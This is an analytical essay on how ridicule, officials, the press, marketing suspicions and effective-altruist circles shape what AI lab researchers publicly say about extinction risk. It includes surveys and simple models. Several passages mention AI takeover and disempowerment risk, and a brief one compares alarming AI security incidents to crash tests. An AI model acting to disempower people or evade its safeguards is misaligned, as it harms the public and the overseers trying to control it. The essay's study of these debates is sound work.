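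The journalist Alex Reisner attended NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, for The Atlantic in San Diego in December 2025, and found many people talking about AI in grand terms. Landymore's *Fear and Loathing* recounts that his article asked whether they were seriously reckoning with the risks or fantasising about scenarios from science fiction. At the same conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called *Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?* to nearly 10,000 people, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025).

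When Ng made his joke, he assumed that serious researchers didn't worry about AI. Reisner and Tufekci could assume that many did, and asked whether they were worrying about the right things, which is a much milder challenge to a lab researcher's reputation. Some hostility remains. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take a survey because he thought many of its questions took a doomer's perspective.

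### Accelerationists and the word "doomer"

Many accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose name parodies effective altruism. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm is one of Silicon Valley's largest start-up investors, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that faster progress would have prevented. On this view, anyone who calls for caution is endangering lives. He also called "existential risk" one of the names for a long campaign against technology.

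The writer Jasmine Sun has given the most detailed account of how the insult works. She goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences in San Francisco and calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". In an interview with 80,000 Hours (held on 4 June 2026, according to the summary by her interviewer, Qureshi), she described a personal project of interviewing researchers from frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, about how optimistic or pessimistic they were. They included friends, acquaintances and strangers.

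Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea what to tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future. Sun said most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, and that a 10% chance of AI "killing everybody" is "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers. When she asked why they kept building AI, many talked about ending disease and drudgery. Others thought somebody would build it anyway, so they might as well try to make it safer and secure a financial stake.

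A few influential people told her a stranger view. At a workshop, one man complained that everyone at the conference was worried about what would happen to humans, when he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He was confiding an unpopular view too, but in that room it was unpopular because most people were concerned for humanity.

Sun's account is good evidence that some lab researchers will talk calmly over coffee about the possible death of everyone. It can't show what share of lab researchers hold any of these views, because she didn't say how many interviews she did and some were with friends. It also doesn't compare what people told her with what they had said in public.

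Qureshi summarises Sun as arguing that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Sun was talking mainly about venture capitalists and start-ups, which she considers the majority of the tech industry. She said it was less true at the labs because many so-called doomers work there. Silicon Valley's factions disagree about a lot, she argued, but most of them believe firmly that technological progress is good. The label makes its target look like an enemy of progress, the sort of pessimist who would have prevented the Industrial Revolution.

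She thinks the label mostly affects young people's career choices. She has noticed a rise in "vice signalling", in which founders show off how little they care about the harm they might do. Her examples were Mechanize, a start-up that advertises its plan to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". She argued that impressionable young people will avoid careers in AI safety if caution looks embarrassing and recklessness looks bold.

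This is plausible, but Sun's best evidence about careers has a different explanation. She said that about half of a friend's cohort of computer science PhD students at Berkeley had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs. She attributed the rush into the labs largely to a fear that people without a stake in AI will have no economic power in future, so those students might have made the same choice even if nobody had been ridiculed as a doomer.

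If the label does put people off safety work, it could lead to fewer public warnings without anyone misstating their beliefs. Someone who would have become a safety researcher might work on faster chips instead, read less about the risks and be sincerely less worried. This would be hard to detect by comparing researchers' public and private statements, because hers would match.

Sun thinks technical safety researchers are better protected. They have established organisations, funding and a professional community. Most of the researchers who make models more capable also want them to behave as intended, partly because badly behaved models are hard to sell. Hinton and other pioneers have given safety work high status among technical people. So, Sun said, safety researchers can put up with being "made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen" and still have the respect of their peers. In the earlier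 model, they can give Andreessen's opinion a weight close to zero.

Sun worries less about lab researchers than about academics, policy researchers and journalists, who have less money and social support. She called "doomer" an "extremely effective insult" in Washington, where the tech right has associated AI safety with "woke" regulation, and named Andreessen and David Sacks among the people who use the word most loosely. This complicates the advice to leave a lab to speak freely. A researcher who resigns to work on policy escapes her employer's rules but is more likely to be ridiculed in her new profession.

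The attacks had become more personal by 2026. In May, the journalist Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders and two AI safety advocates, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, as China's stooges. His essay is among the links for Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. In October, the newsletter writer thezvi claimed in *AI #189* that opponents were mainly attacking anyone connected to AI safety, especially effective altruists. Wright and thezvi are both on the side being attacked and may exaggerate. But if they are even partly right, a lab researcher with effective-altruist friends has a reason to sound more moderate than she is, or to keep those friendships quiet.

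Accelerationists also have some support among lab leaders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. By autumn 2026 he had backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a headline that Shapira links to. While he was donating, an OpenAI researcher who argued for a slowdown would have been disagreeing with a senior executive as well as with strangers online.

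### Officials

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards artificial general intelligence. Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that their posts were "deranged and/or dishonest". Obsolete quotes all three remarks.

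The officials were partly right. Most of the safety advocates Obsolete interviewed said that their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive had moved slightly later over the previous year. But Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", since a danger twenty years away still needs preparation. The claim "proven wrong" also looks weaker now. At The Curve, a conference for lab staff, safety advocates, funders and politicians in Berkeley in autumn 2026, Pariser found that people's timelines to superintelligence felt "uncomfortably short".

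Sacks criticised one lab more directly in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his own fear of what AI was becoming, Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering to win regulation that suited it. Other Anthropic staff could see that a personal essay had led a White House official to attack the whole company. If they became more careful afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether they were protecting their own reputations or their employer.

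In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, criticised Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael told a defence conference it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and that people's fears of data centres and of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He also said he was less worried because the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. This argument concerned remedies and didn't address Coxon's claim about what lab staff believe. Several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed Coxon.

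Michael had already shown how much officials can harm a lab. Earlier in 2026 he had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted to ban the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. As the talks failed, Michael said on social media that Dario Amodei had a "God-complex". The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut off its defence work, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its chatbot, Claude. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) reports that, after the Pentagon's decision, Michael said on a podcast that he needed a partner who wouldn't "wig out in the middle". By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

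The dispute was about what the military may do with Claude, so the government was not punishing a company for talking about extinction. Afterwards, Anthropic was publicly conciliatory on military matters even as it prepared to sue, pointing out that it had never objected to particular military operations. But its staff were blunt about extinction. Constantin reports that while one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon was still undecided, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He had reason to keep quiet at that time, which suggests that officials' displeasure does not strongly affect what Anthropic's researchers say about catastrophe.

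Officials can also reward people who give warnings. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *New York* magazine that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, at least six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one, asking what they should do, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Soares doesn't work for a lab, but a lab researcher who wants influence in Washington could now reasonably expect a frank warning to improve their access to some officials and reduce it with others.

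### Did ridicule change what anyone said?

There is plenty of evidence that people mocked the subject, but very little that the mockery changed what any particular lab researcher said. Dan Hendrycks's remark about leaders who worried only in private and Coxon's claim that executives choose their words to "sound sensible" were both about other people. The six speakers in *Why They Disagree* who alleged denial or self-censorship were also describing others, and they attributed it to how unsettling the risks are.

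Bengio, the best source on his own motives, says that he looked away from the risk because it was painful to think that his life's work might be destructive: "Most of us want to see ourselves as fundamentally good." He doesn't blame ridicule, though he knew that it happened, since he disapproves of people who mock others' views as science fiction. His explanation differs from preference falsification because a person who protects her self-image in this way deceives herself and then tells others what she sincerely believes.

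Bengio is an unusual witness, however, because he was a university professor with a Turing Award and had much less to fear from his colleagues than a 26-year-old engineer who wanted a job at Meta. People who have kept quiet because of ridicule also can't easily say so without ending their silence. More of them should be able to speak now that the subject is respectable, since admitting to an old fear of embarrassment carries little risk. The shortage of such admissions is weak evidence that the fear was never very strong among people who now speak publicly, but it is almost no evidence about people who still don't.

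The closest thing to direct evidence about current staff is thezvi's commentary on interviews with lab employees published by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. He says most such interviews are with former employees because current ones are discouraged from talking, "primarily via cultural pressure", and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He doesn't say who applies this pressure. At Anthropic, it is unlikely to come from contempt for doomers, because many senior people there share their worry. Loyalty to the company, or a wish not to cause trouble for colleagues, would explain the silence better.

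People who have just resigned could reveal more, because they have less reason to flatter their colleagues. Robert O'Callahan quit his job at Google in autumn 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. In his public explanation, he said he had "loved the people".

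## Press mockery and the charge that warnings are marketing

A researcher who quits with a public warning also draws attention from journalists and commentators, who can mock her, question her motives or argue that she is wrong. Better evidence about AI can help her answer an argument, but it does little to counter a joke about her age or a suspicion about her shares.

### Mockery, suspicion and disagreement

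Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, a story for the technology site Futurism, Landymore described the letter as "poetry-laden" and "painfully devoid of specifics". He mentioned Sharma's work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but ended with Sharma's plan to study poetry and a footnote about "CosmoErotic Humanism". The complaint about specifics was fair, because Sharma hadn't said how AI might cause a disaster or how likely one was. This also meant that Landymore had little to dispute.

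Jacob Coxon was much more specific when he resigned in September, but commentators found other things to mock. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put "AI researcher" in scare quotes and stressed that the 27-year-old had spent only four months at Anthropic. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but the scare quotes were just an insult, since Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI.

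Other commentators doubted Coxon's motive. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* called it "a curious time" to leave Anthropic and talk up AI's destructive power, since the company was about to go public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. The writer allowed that Coxon might be sincere, but thought his insistence that this was "not a marketing stunt" stood out because such warnings so often are marketing stunts.

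Critics can dispute a warning without attacking anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many people, Hanania's *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (8 September 2026) compared the most worrying AI security incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. It also argued that dangerous inventions usually reveal their risks quickly. A lab researcher who disagrees could look for the same behaviour in a system with its normal protections switched on.

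People often combine an argument with an insult. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that doomers wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience, whereas any real system is good at some problems, bad at others and limited by what it can observe. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will surpass people. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", so people who dismiss the risk get insulted too.

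### Warnings as advertising

The charge that warnings are marketing predates the current wave of resignations. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers because it sells "fearsome power". This version of the charge is easy to attack because it suggests the company is frightening people on purpose.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, made a better version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune on 9 October. He pointed out that AI is extremely expensive and that its business model is still speculative. The investment will pay off only if people use AI throughout their lives, which they will do only if they think it is very good. He reasoned that a technology that could kill everyone must be very good at something: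 "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He concluded that warnings from Coxon, Dario Amodei and others are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but that the risks could also be real.

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who says that Facebook can brainwash voters accepts the company's own claim that it is very good at influencing people, and repeats that claim to potential advertisers. Similarly, a listener can take from an extinction warning the idea that AI will be enormously powerful, and forget the danger. Because the label describes a warning's effect on its audience, even an accurate warning can be criti-hype.

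In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied the term to Coxon and to Evan Hubinger, who had backed Coxon while staying at Anthropic. Seymour doesn't doubt their sincerity. He argues that the danger becomes the reason to build AI, because conscientious people think somebody worse will build it if they don't. He adds that such fears helped justify founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind in 2015, years before ChatGPT.

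Seymour also thinks the warnings are wrong. He says that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, and that people who give the warnings start by using "goal" as a convenient description of a model's behaviour, then treat the goal as a real cause. But a faulty thermostat can still overheat a house, so a system could do serious damage even if Seymour is right about its goals.

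Anthropic has used this fear in a commercial, shown during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026. A voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, responded, "i thought this was satire". The commercial is good evidence that a lab can see commercial value in public fear, though Anthropic was using it to promote its own trustworthiness, with the tagline "There's hope in hard questions". Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that labs don't usually advertise with images of death.

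People with no product to sell can also spread criti-hype. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that nominally independent doomers exaggerated what language models would do. He suggests that this hype may partly explain why Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth was so aggressive when Anthropic tried to restrict military uses of its AI. If Marcus is right, the hype that gave Anthropic free advertising also contributed to the loss of its defence work.

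Some of the industry's harshest critics dislike the marketing charge. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry about AI surveillance and job losses, and call it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss everything as hype. If AI can cause these harms, telling people it is a con won't protect them.

### Warnings as a bid for friendly regulation

The other common suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that serve them. People on both the right and the left hold this suspicion, though they suspect rather different things.

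The conservative broadcaster Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, says that Anthropic is spending cash quickly as it heads toward a stock market listing and wants the federal government to halt its competitors before Meta's open-source models catch up. He cites David Sacks and Vice President JD Vance, who have asked why anyone who believes AI will end humanity would run an AI company. Stoller (2026), writing from the anti-monopoly side in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how the government controls them.

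A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress leaked in October 2026. It would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. In *AI #191*, Zvi described the draft as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company trying to shut out competitors would normally want strict rules that only it could afford to follow. A weak bill therefore fits Stoller's suspicion better than Erickson's, although even weak rules could burden a small competitor if they required a lot of paperwork.

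Readers can learn little about the average researcher from either version, because she doesn't draft bills. But while her employer is lobbying, a journalist can reasonably wonder whether her warning is part of the lobbying.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October, Alexander (2026) replied to suspicions that companies warn of extinction to hype their products, distract people from present harms or capture regulators. He called all of them "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

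Unaffiliated experts are worried too. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and observes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Together, these points are strong evidence that the labs didn't invent the fear to sell chatbots, although Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider because he worked at Google until 2023.

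Alexander goes further and says that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than anyone else. His examples can't show that, because he doesn't compare the share of each group that speaks out. A professor in Montreal being worried also can't explain why a particular company publicises its own worries.

**Lab leaders feared AI's risks before they founded their companies.** In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

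The 2013 transcript is excellent evidence that Amodei didn't make up his fear for investors, and Brockman evidently didn't think Hedley's proposal would bring in money. But Amodei could have been sincere in 2013 and still have noticed by 2026 that the same belief helped him recruit staff and stand out from OpenAI. The transcript also isn't evidence about employees who joined last year.

**The plot would be bad business.** Alexander calls such a plot "incredibly dumb", and polls that thezvi quotes give this view some support. Nearly 80% of Americans favour slowing or stopping AI development, 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities want the government to act immediately. A company that wanted little regulation would be unlikely to encourage these opinions, although voters ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance.

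thezvi adds that labs wouldn't discourage their own staff from discussing extinction if they wanted to spread the idea. This argument is weaker than it looks. Plenty of companies pay for advertising and also forbid their employees to talk to reporters, because they want to control the message.

Investors may also react differently from voters. The New Republic argues that AI leaders often issue a terrifying warning and then raise a huge sum, but lab leaders do both so often that almost any warning will come shortly before a fundraising round. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after Coxon resigned. The warnings didn't prevent the sale, but the company's fast-growing revenue is a simpler explanation for investors' interest than the warnings. A proper test would compare how investors behave after prominent warnings with how they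 behave after equally prominent AI news that frightened nobody.

Alexander therefore refutes a conspiracy theory that Serazio and Seymour didn't propose. A lab could hire people who are sincerely afraid, let them talk when their fears make the company look powerful or responsible, and discourage them from talking when it would threaten a product launch. Every public statement would be honest, but the public record as a whole would still suit the company. To show that researchers overstate the risk, critics would need examples of researchers whose private estimates are lower than their published ones, and neither Serazio nor Seymour gives any.

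### What a worried researcher can do about it

Mockery gives a researcher a reason to soften her wording, since "we should take this seriously" is harder to laugh at than "we may all be dead by 2030". But Landymore mocked Sharma's letter for being vague. The public statement least likely to be mocked is probably a dull, specific one about a test result, with no overall estimate of the danger.

Warnings that name a date are particularly risky. In *AI #194* (November 2026), Zvi warned that if the world looks normal after 2027, some people will say that everyone who thought disaster was possible by then has been discredited. He accused some of them of already preparing this argument, partly to scare people out of giving warnings. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2027 is saying that it probably won't happen by then, but a journalist may still mock her in 2028 as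 if her forecast had failed.

The marketing charge is harder to avoid because it makes any strong statement suspect, however carefully the researcher words it. Keeping her job adds to the suspicion, because if Anthropic doesn't punish her for an alarming post, a sceptic can conclude that the company approved of it. Jasmine Sun has said that editors ask whether such claims are "just marketing", and Seymour described Hubinger's statement as "officially sanctioned". Staying also draws criticism of its own. Zeteo called it "capitalist nihilism" that people like Hubinger keep developing a technology they think could cause extinction. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% and wants to stay could escape that accusation by saying 1%.

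A researcher can also leave the company, preferably at a financial loss, which makes it difficult to accuse her of trying to inflate its share price. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon gave up his unvested equity and, in November 2026, pledged to donate his remaining equity.

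Resigning and giving up equity might help a researcher show that a warning is sincere. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider thinks half the lab researchers who give warnings are sincere and half are promoting their company. If 20% of the sincere ones would resign and give up their equity, but only 1% of the promoters would, then a researcher who does so is about 95% likely to be sincere.

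| Sincere researchers who resign | Promoters who resign | Chance that someone who resigns is sincere | Chance that someone who stays is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 34% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

As more sincere people leave, outsiders have more reason to distrust those who stay. The bottom row represents a suspicion Landymore raised when writing about Sharma's letter, that such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the employee or a new start-up. He conceded that Sharma, with his poetry degree, didn't seem to be selling anything to do with AI. Resigning also didn't protect Coxon from Bode's mockery, because it addresses only doubts about motive.

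People who are worried disagree about whether quitting is right. Alexander has argued against the view that worried employees must leave regardless of what competing labs do. Zvi disagreed in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, where he claimed that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works", and doing so did bring Coxon publicity.

### Which researchers get quoted

That publicity has the opposite effect to ridicule. O'Connell (2026), a sceptic, spent months among AI doomsayers over a decade ago, when they were a fringe group. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, he writes that after Coxon resigned he found headlines about human extinction in the New York Times and the Financial Times. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher had set off a global panic by repeating claims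 that others had made for years. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that reporters treat people in the industry as experts, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, claims that even staid publications constantly print predictions of extinction or utopia. These are the impressions of people who think reporters neglect their side. Checking them would require comparing the researchers journalists interview with the ones they quote.

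If the critics are right, newspapers could give readers a badly distorted picture of what researchers believe even if every researcher says what she thinks and is quoted accurately. For example, if 70 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 1%, 20 put it at 10% and 10 put it at 50%, their average estimate is 7.7%. If journalists were three times as likely to quote someone who says 10% as someone who says 1%, and ten times as likely to quote someone who says 50%, the average estimate quoted in newspapers would be about 25%.

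When reporters favor higher risk estimates, researchers can also be tempted to exaggerate. A researcher who sees that reporters ignore "a few percent" and call back about "more than 10%" might start rounding up. Coverage would look much the same whether researchers were exaggerating or reporters were only selecting the higher estimates.

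## What safety and effective-altruist circles expect

Some reporters favour high estimates of catastrophic risk, and safety circles may too. Those reporters are mostly strangers to a lab researcher, but for many researchers, safety circles include close friends, former colleagues and people who might employ them if they left the lab.

### Friends, funders and jobs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members come together through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety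 papers on the forums. She learned which views on AI count as sensible before she met her colleagues, so she may still care about forum members' opinions even if everyone at work ridicules them.

Mother Jones called safety and effective-altruist circles a "small world" in November 2026, citing the marriage of Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and four METR researchers had just spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One co-author of their report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from the labs, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees.

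According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, such ties are ordinary, and probably every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Much of the money also comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism and pays for most of Transformer's work. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Donors close to effective altruism also fund many of the programmes that train new safety researchers.

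Personal reputation matters a lot in this field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take somebody he already knew. Funding probably matters less than friendship to current lab staff, who earn far more than most nonprofits could pay. Funding would matter more to a researcher thinking of leaving.

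Ahmed, a critic of the community, has called its ideas hype. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, she said that its members publish research on forums without peer review and build on each other's work quickly because they think the problem is urgent. She also said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the AI safety field. Taking the risk seriously can therefore bring public recognition as well as the approval of friends.

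### How worried the leaders are

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine let the organisers share their answers.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
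| Mean | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% |
| Lowest and highest | 5% and 95% |
| Respondents at 70% or above | 9 of 59 |

The 25% is not quite a median p(doom), because the question doesn't mention AI and combines two outcomes that people in safety circles often want to separate. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another thought most of the danger came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

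The organisers published the answers and comments without names, and the results exclude people who refused to share theirs. The organisers didn't say whether they could see who gave each answer. This was more private than a signed post, but a respondent who wanted another invitation might still have thought about how the answer would look.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused the summit of creating an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same group, polled them and then announced what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The criticism is more convincing for the survey's questions about priorities than for its probabilities, because the disputed memos were arguments for more work on the danger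 of people using AI to seize power. Respondents did want more work on that, and leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. They would be unlikely to favour spending less on AI takeover if they were competing to sound frightened of AI.

No respondent gave an estimate below 5%, but the answers above that varied widely, so safety circles may have a minimum respectable level of concern but no preferred number. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size*, another post on the forum, drew a similar comment from someone who had spent several years around the community outside the Bay Area. The commenter said that people there very commonly argue that even a 1%, 5% or 10% risk is enough to justify action.

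If a safety circle approved of any estimate above a minimum of 5%, the researcher in the earlier model who believed 10% could say 10% instead of 13.8%. A colleague who believed 1% would still feel some pressure and, with the same weight of 0.5, would say about 1.7%. The survey can't show whether such a minimum exists, because people who think the risk is 1% have little reason to attend a summit about it.

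### Soares's case for blunt speech

Nate Soares thinks people in these circles usually say too little. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and tend to treat the risk of extinction as a shameful thing to believe in if she does. They are more likely to take it seriously if she describes it as an obvious and serious threat. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the labs don't.

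Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. Their boldest remarks were about risks such as AI perhaps helping Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping humanity out, in a process that might start within three years. The guests had softened their views for someone who was apparently more worried than they sounded. But some of Soares's acquaintances suspect that officials tell supporters what they want to hear, and this official may have been doing so, since the guests were people who worry about AI.

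Soares also described an argument with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too weak. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports, and that politicians had noticed the mismatch and suspected an attempt at regulatory capture. He admitted that the episode fits both explanations.

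His other evidence is how advance readers responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the very blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised the friend who had worked on SB 1047. But most elected officials declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI, the group closest to a lab researcher's colleagues. Nobody sent similar readers a more cautious version, so the praise doesn't show that bluntness worked better than caution would have.

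Soares does not ask anyone to exaggerate. One of his examples of cowardice is a person who thinks the danger is substantial but says it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". A commenter who disagreed with much of the post still liked the advice about tone, and thought it would work for someone who believed only that the threat was real and society should do more about it. Another commenter warned that listeners feel insulted when a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious.

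If researchers followed Soares's advice exactly, they would understate the risk less and would not overstate it. But an uncertain researcher might copy his confident manner. She could say "this is ridiculously risky" without giving a false number, and listeners would probably think she was much surer than she was.

### The demand that lab staff take a stand

In 2025, two writers on LessWrong argued that people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, but would privately prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence, should say so publicly. These staff should also press their employers to promise not to punish anyone for speaking out. They added that everyone else in safety circles should praise those who did so and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a lab and kept quiet.

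One writer gave a disguised account of several private conversations with friends who worked at labs. The friend in the account refuses to call publicly for an international agreement because it would mean losing so much face with colleagues, and worries about being fired. The writer tells the friend that this feels like a betrayal. A lab researcher in that position will disappoint either her colleagues or her friends.

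Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, replied in the comments. He disagreed with the premise because he thought a ban was politically out of reach and governments would probably implement one badly, and he didn't think making AI safe was so hard that every current approach would fail. He also rejected the tactics. He said most public statements by lab employees would go unnoticed, and any that attracted attention might annoy people inside the lab and reduce the researcher's influence there. He asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree before they concluded that the lab had corrupted him.

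Soares said that several elected officials had told him they found it telling that people at the labs weren't asking for everyone to stop. He thought that even a dozen respected researchers at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He suggested that they briefly call for a stop on every podcast, as Cato the Elder is said to have ended his speeches by calling for the destruction of Carthage. Nanda expected a company to respond by barring such researchers from talking to the media. Soares answered that in that case the lab was using its safety researchers to look respectable, and leaving would probably be better.

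During this exchange, Nanda said that anyone who took a recent podcast appearance of his to be everything he thought might draw some wrong conclusions. Named employees of frontier labs rarely admit this. He said he tries to say only true things in interviews, but is careful with the more provocative ones and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He attributed this hedging and omission to what large companies will tolerate from employees who speak to the press, and didn't mention ridicule. He has still publicly put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, so his caution seems to affect his commentary more than his risk estimate.

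Other people who have worked at the labs described very different pressures. One who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, especially at OpenAI, but in hindsight often saw nothing concrete to fear. Someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that expressing such views inside the company carried no great penalty, which fits Samuel Marks's remark about worried senior staff there. An OpenAI employee told the same forum that the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny.

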